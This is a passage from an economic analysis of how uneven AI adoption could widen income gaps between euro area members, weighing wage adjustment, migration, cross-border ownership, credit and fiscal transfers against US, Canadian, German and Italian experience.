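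The Apply AI Strategy followed in October 2025. It directs about 1 billion euros, largely from existing EU programmes, to AI adoption in public administration and ten industries, including health care, manufacturing and energy. It calls for organisations to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve, and gives the EU's network of digital advice centres the job of helping smaller firms try it.

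The second programme matters more for the gap between members, but its one billion euros comes to only a little over 2 euros per inhabitant. The far larger sum for computing will go to a handful of places, and a firm in Thessaloniki that lacks trained staff will not gain much from a data centre, wherever it is. Neither programme gives priority to members that are behind. Firms that know how to apply for EU money will tend to get it, and the fast member has more of them.

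Results are hard to see so far. The share of EU firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 13.5 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025, according to Eurostat, but most of that rise came before either programme could have spent much. The ECB's figure of about 70 per cent is higher because it weights large firms more heavily and includes even the most casual use.

### If machines do the work

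Cutting wages or moving abroad helps workers only if employers want to hire them, and automation could weaken that demand. Suppose an export industry has 100 jobs, wages make up 60 per cent of its costs, and each 1 per cent off the price brings 3 per cent more sales. A 10 per cent pay cut lowers the price by 6 per cent, sales rise by 18 per cent, and the industry hires 18 people. If AI takes over half of the work, so that 50 jobs remain and wages make up 35 per cent of costs, the same pay cut lowers the price by 3.5 per cent, sales rise by about 10 per cent, and the industry hires 5 people.

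Migration also does less to offset job losses if AI cuts demand for bookkeepers in both Vienna and Lyon. In Blanchard and Katz's data, workers in states that lost jobs could move to neighboring states that had not. The China shock may have led so few people to move partly because furniture makers were laying off workers everywhere.

The argument that automation closes both routes needs all of the following to be true:

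- AI mostly takes over tasks, instead of helping people do them.
- It costs so little that no acceptable wage can compete with it.
- It reaches the other members at about the same time.
- Growing industries and new kinds of work do not hire the people it displaces.

Wage cuts are more useful for keeping jobs in the early years of automation, while AI is still expensive to put to use, and become less useful as it gets cheaper. If AI costs 10 euros per hour of work saved, a worker who accepts 9 euros an hour keeps the job, but if it costs 1 euro, the worker loses the job at any wage a person could live on.

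The best regional evidence for displacement comes from the United States. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, compared 722 commuting zones between 2010 and 2021 by the share of local firms that would be using AI given each area's mix of industries. To avoid confusing cause and effect, Huang predicted that share from where industries were in 1990 and how much the same industries use AI in Europe. In zones at the 75th percentile of exposure, the employment rate fell by an extra 1.25 percentage points and the average wage by an extra 3 per cent, compared with zones at the 25th. Men, middle-skilled workers, and the youngest and oldest workers lost most.

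These are differences between places, and the whole country can still gain. In Huang's model, AI that cuts costs by 27 per cent raises national employment and wages, because cheaper goods and higher incomes create jobs elsewhere, while AI that cuts costs only a little destroys more jobs than it creates. The size of the effects is hard to believe, because one more AI-using firm in every thousand raises national output by 2.3 to 5.5 per cent, and adoption has since risen by far more than one firm in a thousand. The study also ends before ChatGPT and counts self-driving warehouse carts as AI. Still, the local losses are what matter for a currency union.

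The evidence from European firms is more encouraging. In an ECB survey, firms that used AI frequently were 4 per cent more likely to be hiring than occasional users, according to The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB*. RTÉ's *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now* contrasts this with a survey by the German Ifo Institute, in which over a quarter of firms expected AI to cut jobs within five years. A growing firm may be taking customers from a local rival, and Huang's method would count both firms. The surveys therefore do not contradict the American result, but they make it less likely that AI has mainly replaced workers in Europe so far.

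If AI mostly augments people, wages stay a large part of costs, so a modest pay cut still wins customers. Firms in the member with faster productivity growth also want more staff, and newcomers with the right skills can be useful there within weeks. Even then, Christine Lagarde expects inequality between workers to rise because employers will want those who use AI best (American Banker, *Lagarde sees danger that AI could breed inequality in Europe*).

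Suppose, as the worst case, that every gain comes from automation, labour is 55 per cent of costs and the machines cost nothing. After ten years, the fast member in the small-gap case would need about 7 per cent fewer workers for the same output, or 0.7 per cent a year. Many more people than that change jobs in a normal year. In the large-gap case, it would need about half as many workers. Competition from China eliminated perhaps 2 million US jobs over twelve years, less than 2 per cent of the total, and the places that lost them were still poorer two decades later.

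## Who owns the gains

When AI takes over part of a job, the money that used to pay for that work goes to the companies that supply and use the AI, and so to their shareholders. Some of those shareholders may live in the slow member. They share in a boom elsewhere without moving there or receiving government payments. People in the slow member can also borrow from the rest of the union to get through a bad period. Economists call both of these private risk sharing.

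### How much American states share

Asdrubali, Sorensen and Yosha (1996), in *Channels of Interstate Risk Sharing*, measured both channels for American states from 1963 to 1990. They started from an identity:

output = (output / income) × (income / disposable income) × (disposable income / consumption) × consumption

Output is what a state produces, while income is what its residents earn, including dividends from other states. Disposable income is what they have after federal taxes and benefits. If a state's output falls by 10 per cent relative to other states and its residents' income falls by only 6 per cent, people elsewhere have borne 40 per cent of the loss, mostly as owners of the state's firms. The difference between the falls in income and disposable income is the part the federal budget absorbed, and the difference between the falls in disposable income and consumption is the part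 residents covered by borrowing or saving less.

The product becomes a sum when expressed in yearly percentage changes. Asdrubali and colleagues removed the change common to all states each year and estimated how much each part moves when output moves. The four shares add up to 100 per cent. They estimate that when a state's output falls by 10 per cent, its income falls by 6.1 per cent, disposable income by 4.8 per cent and consumption by 2.5 per cent.

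Gervais and Hosseini (2026), in *Risk Sharing across U.S. States and EU Countries*, applied the same method to newer data and to the 27 EU countries:

| Share of a yearly output shock absorbed by | US states, 1963–90 | US states, 2010–19 | EU countries, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital markets | 39% | 42% | 3% |
| Federal budget, or transfers between countries | 13% | 7% | −1% |
| Credit and saving | 23% | 36% | 37% |
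| Nothing (consumption changes) | 25% | 15% | 61% |

Credit now works about as well in Europe as in the United States. Nearly all of the remaining difference lies in ownership.

The exact shares are uncertain. Gervais and Hosseini estimate that between 1996 and 2007 credit made American consumption swing more, and that 43 per cent of a shock reached consumption. Melitz thought the original American figures for capital markets were probably too high. Alcidi, D'Imperio and Thirion (2023), using more comparable data, also found a smaller American advantage in those markets than earlier studies had.

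*Changing patterns of risk sharing channels in the United States and the euro area*, a study by Cimadomo, Giuliodori and other ECB and university economists, estimates that only around 30 per cent of a shock is smoothed in the euro area. It finds that ownership was the main channel until the 2008 crisis and then collapsed. Credit grew in its place, probably helped by the official loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal. The finding on ownership before the crisis fits *Risk Sharing Through Capital Gains*, in which Balli, Kalemliozcan and Sorensen found that income from abroad smoothed about 14 per cent of euro area shocks in the years before the crisis.

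A federation does not need large private risk sharing if its government does more. In *Interstate Risk Sharing in Germany 1970-2006*, Hepp and von Hagen found that before unification, private capital and labour markets absorbed about 19 per cent of a shock to a West German state, credit 17 per cent and government 50 per cent.

### Why the cushion shrinks

Gervais and Hosseini traced 85 to 93 per cent of the American capital-market figure to firms protecting wages, rather than to households holding shares in companies across the country. When a state's output falls by 1 per cent, earnings there fall by only about 0.55 per cent in the first year, because firms take much of the loss as lower profits. Many of their shareholders live in other states, so the loss spreads across the country. French firms protect wages in a similar way, but French people own most of the shares, so the loss stays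 in France.

As wages catch up, ownership offsets less of a shock. Capital markets absorb 49 per cent of a shock to an American state over one year, but only 27 per cent over five years. An AI gap would build up over a decade or more, so 27 per cent is the better guide. At that rate, ownership would reduce the 30-point income difference in the large-gap case to about 22 points. At the EU's rate of 3 per cent, the difference would still be about 29 points.

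### Borrowing against a lasting loss

Borrowing works well when a fall in income is temporary. Suppose a member's income falls from 100 to 95 for three years and then recovers. Its people can borrow 5 a year and keep spending 100. They then owe about 15, and interest at a real rate of 2 per cent costs them 0.3 a year, which they will hardly notice.

If income stays at 95, the same strategy fails. After twenty years of borrowing 5 a year, they owe about 120 with interest. They then have to cut their spending by the 5 they had been borrowing, and by another 2.4 a year to pay the interest. Lenders would foresee this and stop lending long before then. The 37 per cent that credit absorbs in Europe measures what happens to consumption within a year, so we can infer little from it about how Europeans would cope with a permanent gap.

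Credit might even flow the other way, from savers in the slow member to people in the fast one who expect to be richer. If the slow member lends 5 a year for ten years, it ends up earning a little over 1 a year in interest, while the income difference in the large-gap case is by then 30.

### Buying before the price rises

Shares can pay off for as long as the gains last, but the return depends on the purchase price. Suppose a company earns 5 a year per share and investors want a return of 5 per cent, so a share costs 100. If investors then learn that AI will permanently double the company's profits, the price rises to 200 almost at once. Someone who bought at 100 now receives 10 a year, while someone who buys at 200 receives the same 10, which is the 5 per cent that any other share would have paid.

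Someone who buys shares after their prices have risen in expectation of AI profits is insured only against AI doing better than investors expected. If the buyer pays 200 when investors expect profits to rise to 10, and profits rise only to 7.5, the price falls to 150 and the buyer loses a quarter of the money. Lane attributes much of the rise in American share prices since early 2023 to AI, so a Greek saver who buys American shares today pays for many of the expected gains in advance.

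Even people who bought early would recover only part of the gap. In the large-gap case, AI adds 40 to the fast member's income and 10 to the slow member's. Suppose that people in each member own the same fraction of the other's profits:

| Fraction of profits owned by people in the other member | Profits take 40% of the gains | Profits take all the gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 and 110 | 140 and 110 |
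| 10% | 138.8 and 111.2 | 137 and 113 |
| 50% | 134 and 116 | 125 and 125 |

Ownership can narrow the gap more when AI automates work than when it augments workers, because owners then get more of the gains. Ownership could in principle close the gap completely in the case where wage cuts and migration help least. But the slow member's 125 is an average. People there who own shares would be well off, while those who live on wages would have gained nothing from AI.

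Closer financial ties between countries can hurt people without savings. Cohen models a two-country monetary union in which some households own financial assets and others don't. Deeper integration gives savers a steadier income, but it also lets capital leave a country for higher returns elsewhere after a bad shock. Workers there then have less capital to work with, so their wages fall, and households without savings lose more than they would with less integration.

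### Where the AI profits are

The hardest case for the euro area is when most of the profits arise outside it. The leading AI companies are American, so when a Spanish firm pays for AI, part of the money goes to the United States. If the firm pays 100 and 30 of that is profit for the AI company, the US federal government takes about 6 in tax, at its rate of 21 per cent, and shareholders get the other 24. If euro area residents own a tenth of the AI company, they get 2.4, and Spain's treasury collects tax on only part of that.

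The US federal government taxes the profits of AI companies in California and pays pensions in Mississippi, so a state with no AI company still benefits from the tax on those profits. The euro area has no common tax on company profits. Each member taxes the profits that companies report in its territory, and American AI companies report only a small part of their profits in most member countries.

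Part of the fivefold rise in euro area payments for American intellectual property is probably an accounting effect, because the Irish subsidiaries of American companies pay large royalties to their parents. At the same time, Lane finds that banks and funds, other companies and households in the euro area have all bought more American technology shares. Investment funds based in the euro area held assets of 22.1 trillion euros at the end of 2025, about half of them invested outside the euro area, according to the ECB's *Financial integration and structure in the euro area* (2026). Not all of that half is in shares or in the United States, and many of the funds' investors live outside the euro area.

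These holdings do not necessarily narrow the gap between members. The Netherlands has most of the euro area's pension fund assets and, in the ECB's survey, the highest share of firms using AI. Most other state pension systems pay today's pensioners out of today's contributions and own no shares. If American AI companies do well, Dutch pensioners will gain more than Greek ones, so foreign shareholdings may widen the Netherlands' lead.

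Investors who own American shares also bear the losses when those shares fall. The ESM warns that the euro area financial sector's large holdings of US assets could amplify market stress. In its adverse scenario, which combines a sharp fall in the value of US assets with prolonged geopolitical tension, euro area growth averages only 0.1 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027.

### Ireland's tax on foreign profits

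Ireland is the exception among euro members, because American companies report very large profits there. Irish GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinationals moved patents and other intellectual property into the country. Irish statisticians therefore also publish modified gross national income, which leaves out most of the profits that belong to foreign owners. In 2024 GDP was about 560 billion euros and modified income about 320 billion.

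This distorts the measurement of risk sharing. When a company moves its patents to Dublin, Irish output jumps, the profits go to shareholders abroad, and Irish consumption hardly changes. Under the method of Asdrubali and colleagues, that looks like capital markets absorbing a shock. Gervais and Hosseini find that leaving out Ireland raises the share of a shock that reaches consumption in the EU in 2010–19 from 61 to 79 per cent. The American lead in risk sharing is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

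Ireland collected about 28 billion euros of corporation tax in 2024, excluding a one-off payment of back taxes by Apple. That was more than a quarter of its total tax revenue and nearly 9 per cent of its modified gross national income. Three companies, probably Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly, paid nearly half of the corporation tax.

If AI raises the profits of American technology companies, Ireland gains tax revenue without owning the companies. It taxes large companies at 15 per cent, so an extra 10 billion euros of profit reported there brings in 1.5 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of Ireland's modified gross national income. Ireland, with 1.5 per cent of the euro area's people, therefore holds the area's main public claim on American AI profits.

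Ireland could also lose this revenue quickly. If one company moved its patents elsewhere and stopped paying 4 billion euros a year, the government would lose about 1.3 per cent of modified income, nearly as much as the large gap with even gains would cost a heavily indebted slow member. Ireland's public debt looks low at about 40 per cent of GDP, but it is close to 70 per cent of modified income.

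Since 2024 Ireland has put 0.8 per cent of GDP a year into the Future Ireland Fund, a savings fund that invests abroad. In effect, it is using tax revenue from a few companies to buy stakes in many. Other members with a temporary windfall from AI could do the same, but most have no such windfall.

### California's tax on share gains

California's revenue depends on many of the same companies, but through its residents' incomes. Personal income tax provides about two-thirds of the revenue in the state's main budget. The top rate is 13.3 per cent, and the state taxes gains on shares at the same rates as wages. Technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares, so a rise in share prices brings in more tax within months.

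When capital gains fall, a state that taxes them loses revenue. Californians reported about 120 billion dollars of capital gains in 2000 and about 33 billion in 2002. At an assumed average tax rate of 9 per cent, the state lost almost 8 billion dollars a year, or about a tenth of its main budget. It also lost revenue from employees' share options.

Voters responded in 2014 by requiring the state to set aside part of its revenue. When capital gains taxes exceed 8 per cent of the main budget's tax revenue, the excess goes into a reserve or towards paying off debt. The rule helps in a short slump, as credit does, but the reserve would run out if AI companies permanently lost their value or moved away.

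Being part of a federation also protects California. The federal government taxes the same gains on shares, at up to 23.8 per cent, so it bears a large part of the loss when they disappear, and it can borrow in its own currency. If Irish corporation tax revenue collapsed, no larger treasury would share the loss, and the government would have to borrow in euros, which it cannot issue.

### The savings and investments union

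The EU's main plan for private risk sharing is the savings and investments union, which the European Commission launched in March 2025 as a successor to its capital markets union. Europeans keep much of their money in bank deposits, and investing in another member country is still more expensive than investing at home. An Italian who owns Finnish shares, for example, may pay Finnish tax on the dividends and then go through a slow procedure to reclaim part of it.

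The ECB describes the parts of the plan in its 2026 report. In November 2025 the Commission proposed measures to strengthen workplace and private pensions. A December 2025 package would make it easier to settle share trades across borders. The Commission also wants EU authorities to supervise more of the largest financial firms, and encourages governments to offer savings accounts that make it simple to buy shares. A separate proposal, EU Inc., would let a start-up use one legal form across the EU.

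In August 2026, legislators hoped to agree on the package by the end of the year, but governments were still divided over central supervision, according to Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026). Meanwhile, the ECB found that equity integration had declined since 2022. Direct investment, in which a company owns a substantial stake in a business in another member country, fell from 42.8 to 38.5 per cent of all cross-border equity investment within the euro area. However, the ECB's indicators show that consumption follows national output much less closely than before.

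In *The Cyclicality Of International Risk Sharing Within The Euro Area*, Asdrubali, Kim and Park (2025) expect the union to help members absorb shocks. They also note that risk sharing usually weakens in recessions, when people need it most.

Gervais and Hosseini recommend having more companies operate across borders, rather than having more households own shares. A German company that owns a factory in Portugal bears part of a Portuguese slump, but it gives nobody in Portugal a share of a German boom. If the slow member's problem is missing out on AI gains elsewhere, its people need to own shares in the companies that make those gains, directly or through a pension fund.

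The plan's two aims conflict. The Commission wants to channel European savings into European companies, which would help start-ups that now move to the United States to raise money. But insuring Europeans against AI gains that arise mostly in America requires putting more of their savings into American shares. If the plan succeeds in keeping AI companies in Europe, savers could own them there, but they could no longer buy at 2022 prices.

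New savings also build up slowly. A worker on 30,000 euros who puts 3 per cent of pay into a pension will have paid in 9,000 euros after ten years. If a tenth of that is in AI companies whose shares then double, the worker makes a one-time gain of 900 euros. In the large-gap case, the same worker would by then earn 9,000 euros a year less than a counterpart in the fast member.

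## Transfers between members

Private savings would make up only a small part of the gains the slow member misses. A common government can transfer more, because it can tax incomes in the fast member and spend the money in the slow one, whether or not anyone there bought shares in time. Federations and the euro area should differ most in these transfers.

### Payments that reverse and payments that don't

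A stabilising transfer offsets a temporary loss. A member receives money during a slump and pays in when its economy does well, so over a few decades each member roughly breaks even. A redistributive transfer keeps flowing from richer members to poorer ones. Governments find stabilising transfers easier to accept because each can expect to receive them at some point, and most proposals for a euro area budget have been of this kind.

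Such a scheme would do little about a lasting AI gap. Suppose a common fund compares each member's income, relative to the union average, with that member's own average over the previous five years, and pays a quarter of any shortfall. In the large-gap case, the slow member's income falls from 100 to 88 per cent of the union average in ten years, or 1.2 points a year. The five-year average trails the current figure by about three years, so the shortfall is 3.6 points and the fund pays 0.9 per cent of the union's average income a year. Once the gap stops growing, the five-year average falls to the current level, and by year fifteen the payment is zero, although the slow member is as far behind as ever. A fund tied to unemployment might never pay at all, because everyone in the slow member could have a job that pays less.

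If a lasting gap calls for a transfer, the transfer therefore has to be redistribution. A transfer may not be needed, since both members are richer than they were and a slow member with full employment is not in a slump. The stability case for a transfer rests on the gap's side effects, such as heavier public debt and the loss of young graduates.

### Why people in a union buy too little insurance

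*Fiscal Unions* (Farhi and Werning, 2017) gives Kenen's older case for a common budget a modern theoretical basis. It shows that members of a currency union would insure each other too little even if people could buy private insurance against every possible event.

In their basic model, firms set the prices of local services in advance. Say that 40 of every 100 euros go on traded goods and 60 on services. If a country in a slump receives 1 euro from abroad, its people consume 1 euro more of traded goods. Relative prices haven't changed, so they keep the two kinds of spending in proportion and buy 1.50 euros more of local services too, which puts idle neighbours back to work. Somebody deciding how much insurance to buy counts only their own extra consumption and leaves out the neighbours' jobs. Hence

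value to the country = value to the buyer × (1 + *k* × *w*)

- *k* is spending on local services divided by spending on traded goods, here 1.5.
- *w* is the labour wedge, the part of an extra hour's value to customers that exceeds what the hour costs the worker. It is zero when the economy runs at the right level, positive in a slump and negative in a boom.

With a wedge of 10 per cent, an insurance payment is worth 15 per cent more to the country than to the person who bought the cover. Governments can correct this by subsidising such insurance or by paying each other directly. A country with its own floating currency doesn't have this problem, because its exchange rate brings the wedge back to zero. The same result holds when each member expects to pay in as much as it takes out, so the argument doesn't depend on generosity towards poorer countries.

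Kehoe and Pastorino (2017), in *Financial Markets and Fiscal Unions*, disagree with Farhi and Werning, arguing that sophisticated financial markets make a union-wide authority unnecessary if its only job is to share risk among members. Much of the dispute is about national taxes. Kehoe and Pastorino let each government adjust its taxes on local services to every shock, which substitutes for exchange-rate adjustment, whereas Farhi and Werning doubt that governments can do this in practice. The dispute matters a little less in practice for the euro area, where capital markets absorb about 3 per cent of a shock.

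Farhi and Werning also study a lasting productivity gain in one member, and their result is awkward to apply to AI because the best policy is a transfer to the member that gained. Suppose one member becomes permanently 5 per cent more productive than the rest. As in Kim and Zhang's model, its goods should become cheaper, but prices fall slowly, so its output starts 5 per cent below what its economy could produce. If a tenth of its spending goes on imports, the transfer cuts this initial shortfall to 1.2 per cent. By Farhi and Werning's formula for prices that never adjust, the transfer would cost the other members about 0.5 per cent of the recipient's GDP a year.

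A stabilising transfer could run from the slow member to the fast one, for the same reason that Mundell's carmakers lost their jobs after becoming more productive. The slow member's parliament seems unlikely to vote for that. As with Kim and Zhang's result, the effect should be small for AI, because prices can adjust while the technology spreads. The argument is a good one for a common budget that deals with ordinary slumps, but it doesn't support payments that narrow a lasting income gap.

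### How much the American budget offsets

Sala-i-Martin and Sachs estimated in *Fiscal Federalism and Optimum Currency Areas* (1991) that when income per person in an American region falls by a dollar, its people pay about 34 cents less in federal tax and receive about 6 cents more in federal payments, so their disposable income falls by only about 60 cents. In Europe, the same loss would have reduced payments to the common budget by half a cent.

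Most later estimates are lower. *How Much Would US Style Fiscal Integration Buffer European Unemployment* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2013) puts the offset at about 25 cents per dollar of lost income, all of it through taxes. If Greece had been covered at that rate when its output per person fell by 26 per cent, it would have received more than 6 per cent of its old income every year. IMF research puts the federal share at 15 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in Germany, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Marginal Revolution's *Do fiscal transfers or markets contribute more to stabilization?* (2015). Asdrubali and colleagues' estimate is similar, at 13 per cent, and Gervais and Hosseini found 7 per cent for the 2010s.

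Estimates of how well transfers insure regions against shocks differ partly because some include permanent redistribution. Mississippi pays less federal tax per person than Massachusetts in good years and bad because it is poorer. Studies that compare income levels count this difference as insurance, while studies that track changes from year to year leave most of it out. Poghosyan, Senhadji and Cottarelli, in *The Role of Fiscal Transfers in Smoothing Regional Shocks*, separate insurance from redistribution for the United States, Canada and Australia. They find that transfers offset 4 to 11 per cent of shocks peculiar to one region, and 13 to 24 per cent of permanent ones. Most of the money moves through federal taxes and payments to individuals.

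The higher range applies to AI, and it suggests that federal budgets cope no worse with a lasting gap than with a recession. A simple example suggests why that range is about right. Suppose a central government taxes all income at 20 per cent and spends the proceeds equally per person. In the large-gap case, the fast member pays 28, the slow member pays 22, and each gets 25 back. The income difference falls by a fifth, from 30 to 24. The share of the gap that closes equals the tax rate, and American federal spending is a little under a quarter of GDP.

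This helps, but at least three-quarters of the gap remains. American states have long lived with that.

### Formulas in Canada and Germany

Some federations add a second layer that evens out what the member governments can spend. Canada's constitution commits the federal government to payments that let every province offer reasonably comparable services at reasonably comparable tax rates. The calculation goes like this:

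1. For each province, officials work out how much it would collect per person if it taxed at the national average rates. They do this for personal income, business income, consumption, property and natural resources, and count at most half of the resource revenue.
2. They compare the result with the average of the ten provinces.
3. A province below the average receives the difference, multiplied by its population. A province above it receives nothing, and pays nothing directly either, since the money comes out of federal taxes.

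In the large-gap case, with provincial taxes at 20 per cent of income, the slow province could raise 22 and the average is 25, so it receives 3. Its own people pay part of that through federal taxes, so the net transfer from the fast province is about 1.7, and the income gap falls from 30 to 26.6. Equalisation makes schools and hospitals similar but leaves private incomes mostly unchanged.

In 2025–26 Canada's equalization programme paid out about 26 billion Canadian dollars, a little under 1 per cent of GDP, and Quebec received about half of it. If AI widened the gaps between provinces, payments would respond late, because they are based on a three-year average with a two-year delay. The total has also grown in line with national GDP since 2009, regardless of the gaps between provinces. If the gaps doubled and GDP didn't, Ottawa would have to scale the payments down to fit that total, unless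 Parliament changed the rule.

Germany goes further. Since 2020 the states have shared value added tax by population, with additions for states whose revenue is below average and deductions for those above it. This closes 63 per cent of a poorer state's shortfall. Federal grants then cover 80 per cent of the remaining gap to 99.75 per cent of the average. A state that starts at 88 per cent of the average, like the slow member, ends up at about 99 per cent. The tax-sharing stage redistributed nearly 19 billion euros in 2024, or 0.4 per cent of GDP, more than half of it from Bavaria.

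### Eastern Germany and southern Italy

Both countries have also attempted the much larger task of raising a poor region to the level of the rest. The dates and amounts below are approximate, because estimates of transfers depend on how one divides national spending.

| | Eastern Germany | Southern Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national population | one fifth | one third |
| Output per person at the start, relative to the rest of the country | 43% (1991) | 53% (1951) |
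| Highest level in the decades that followed | 75% (2018) | 60% (early 1970s) |
| Recent level | at least 75% | 55% |
| Net transfers, relative to the GDP of the rest of the country | 4% a year in the 1990s | 4% a year in the 2010s |

West Germans paid for reunification through social insurance contributions, federal borrowing and a surcharge of 5.5 per cent on income tax bills, which most taxpayers stopped paying only in 2021. Estimates of the net cost over the first 25 years range from 1.5 to 2 trillion euros. Around two-thirds went on pensions, unemployment benefits and other social spending. Eastern output per person rose to about two-thirds of the western level within five or six years, as investors rebuilt factories and the government rebuilt roads and telephone lines. It then took more than twenty years to rise by another ten percentage points.

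The slow member in the large-gap case would have 79 per cent of the fast member's income. Eastern Germany has needed three decades of payments to reach roughly that share of western income. The comparison somewhat understates what transfers can do, because the east began with an obsolete economy and wages that rose far ahead of productivity, and a member that is only slow with AI would have neither problem. But it suggests that the last part of a gap is the hardest to close.

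In Italy a development agency, the Cassa per il Mezzogiorno, began in 1950 by building aqueducts and roads and reclaiming land, and later subsidised steelworks and chemical plants. The south gained on the north for about twenty years, then lost ground, and the gap has hardly changed since. In the early 1970s, rising oil prices hurt the heavy industries that the agency had brought in, employers and unions abolished the regional wage scales that had let southern firms pay less, and public money shifted from construction towards pensions and government jobs. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell from the record how much each of them mattered.

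Wages probably mattered a good deal. Tito Boeri, Andrea Ichino, Enrico Moretti and Johanna Posch found in 2021 that German wages vary much more with local productivity than Italian wages do, and estimated that German-style wage bargaining would raise Italian employment by about a tenth. If a slower member receives transfers but also adopts the faster member's pay scales, the transfers have to make up for the jobs lost to those scales.

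### What the EU moves today

The EU's yearly budget is about 1 per cent of its members' combined income. For 2026, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU annual budget* (2025) gives the governments' negotiating position as about 186 billion euros. Most of the budget goes to farmers and poorer regions, and most governments get much of their contribution back. The German Economic Institute in Cologne calculates that Germany made the largest net contribution in 2024, about 13 billion euros or 0.3 per cent of its GDP, followed by France with about 5 billion. It lists Greece as the largest net recipient, with about 3.5 billion euros or 1.5 per cent of its GDP, ahead of Poland and Romania.

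The recovery fund of 2020 was the one large exception. The EU borrowed on behalf of all its members, for the first time on this scale, and offered governments grants and cheap loans in return for agreed reforms and investments, which they had to complete by 31 August 2026. ECB economists estimated in 2024 that the programme would raise euro area GDP by 0.4 to 0.9 per cent by 2026. This was well below early hopes, partly because governments were slow to spend.

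The transfers between members in the EU's pandemic recovery fund were smaller than its headline size. Italy's plan was worth 194 billion euros, but 122 billion of that was loans. Italy received the other 72 billion as grants, but it will also pay about 12 per cent of the cost of all members' grants, or some 43 billion. That leaves a net transfer of about 29 billion euros, or 0.2 per cent of GDP a year over six years. The same calculation for Greece gives about 1 per cent a year.

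EU governments are now negotiating the budget for 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed 1.98 trillion euros, about 1.26 per cent of the EU's national income, including repayments on the recovery fund's debt. The European Parliament wants 10 per cent more (eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*). In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, proposed 1.78 trillion, which would cut spending outside the EU by 21 per cent (The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026)).

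EU leaders discussed the seven-year budget for more than twelve hours and gave up early on 27 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026) reports that Spain and Italy wanted more for farms and regions, while Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more for defence. The leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December, though Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports serious doubt over a deal this year.

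New revenue could help break the deadlock, but it is also in dispute. Agence Europe's *Issue of own resources emerges as one of key sticking points* (2026) describes how EU taxes and levies, which officials call own resources, became a main obstacle in June. Romano's *To break the deadlock, the EU is banking on new own resources* reports that all 27 governments agreed that month to resume work on them.

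An earlier draft of the budget took most of its cuts from foreign spending and the new competitiveness fund and spared farms and regions, Agence Europe reported. This shows which spending tends to be protected when money is short. It has mixed effects on an AI gap, because the regional money goes to poorer places but the competitiveness money is more likely to pay for new technology.

### The price of halving the gap

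Transferring 1 unit from the fast member to the slow one narrows the difference between them by 2. To halve the 30-unit difference in the large-gap case, the fast member must transfer 7.5 units a year, or 5.4 per cent of its income. In the small-gap case it must transfer 0.5 units, or about 0.5 per cent.

| | Small gap | Large gap | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by the fast member, share of its income | 0.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% (Germany, net) |
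| Received by the slow member, share of its income | 0.5% | 6.8% | 1.5% (Greece, net) |
| Transfer as a share of joint income | 0.2% | 3.0% | about 1% (the whole EU budget) |

The small-gap transfer is slightly more than Germany already pays and less than Greece already receives. Governments could find the money, although a 2 per cent difference hardly calls for it. As a share of income, the large-gap transfer is about eighteen times Germany's present net payment. It is also more than west Germans paid in the 1990s, when the money went to fellow citizens rather than to halving an income gap with people in another country.

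Transfers cost each person in the fast member more when the slow member has a larger share of the population. If the slow member has a fifth of the population, as eastern Germany has, each person there must receive 12 units, which costs people in the fast member 3 units each, or 2.1 per cent of their income. If it has a third, as in southern Italy, the cost is 3.6 per cent. The euro area could afford to raise incomes in one or two small members, but not in Italy, France and Spain if all three were slow.

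How much a common budget narrows the gap also depends on where the money is spent. If it is spent equally per person, the share of the gap closed equals the tax rate, so halving the gap would take a tax of half of all income. If it is all spent in the slow member, a tax of 5.4 per cent would be enough. A small budget can therefore redistribute a lot only if it is openly a payment from some members to others, the form voters find hardest to accept.

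On these figures, the third step of the argument holds for the euro area in the large-gap case. No existing transfer scheme, and none under discussion in Brussels, comes near the size required. The proposed budget totals for 2028 to 2034 differ from one another by only a fraction of 1 per cent of income.

### Four designs

Proposals for a larger common budget differ mainly in what triggers a payment and who has to approve it.

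| Design | Trigger | Formula | Funding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reinsurance | Unemployment well above the member's own average | A share of the extra benefit costs | Regular contributions from members | Automatic |
| Enlarged globalisation adjustment fund | A mass layoff | Cost of retraining per worker | EU budget | Governments and Parliament approve each case |
| Common borrowing | A political decision | Population, income and unemployment | EU bonds, repaid from later budgets | Unanimity, then ratification |
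| Levy on AI | None, it only raises money | Whatever governments agree | AI sales, profits or computing power | Unanimity |

Unemployment reinsurance has the longest history. European officials discussed a common benefit scheme in the 1970s, the economist Sebastian Dullien worked out detailed versions from 2007, and Olaf Scholz proposed one as Germany's finance minister in 2018. Under reinsurance, national systems keep paying the benefits and a European fund covers part of the cost in a bad slump. If the fund pays half of the cost beyond the first extra point of unemployment, a member whose unemployment jumps by 5 points receives about 0.4 per cent of its GDP, assuming benefits are 40 per cent of the average wage and wages are 55 per cent of GDP. That would help if AI caused sudden layoffs, including in the member with faster productivity gains, but it would do nothing for a member whose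 people have jobs but low pay.

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps workers after large layoffs with retraining, job searches and starting a business. Since 2021 it has covered jobs lost to automation as well as trade. In 2024 governments cut its yearly limit from 186 million to 30 million euros in 2018 prices. Enlarging it would be cheap. If 1 per cent of the EU's roughly 200 million workers lost their jobs to AI each year and the fund spent 5,000 euros on each, it would need 10 billion euros a year, or about 0.05 per cent of GDP. This aid is easier to defend because it goes to people rather than governments, but it would not close most of a lasting income gap, because most of that gap is between people who have kept their jobs.

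Common borrowing can raise large sums quickly, as the recovery fund did. It suits a one-off effort, such as training and equipping the slow member's firms in the first years, but it can't fund a permanent transfer. Borrowing 3 per cent of joint income a year for thirty years would create a debt of around 90 per cent of one year's income, before counting interest or growth, and members would still have to repay it out of taxes.

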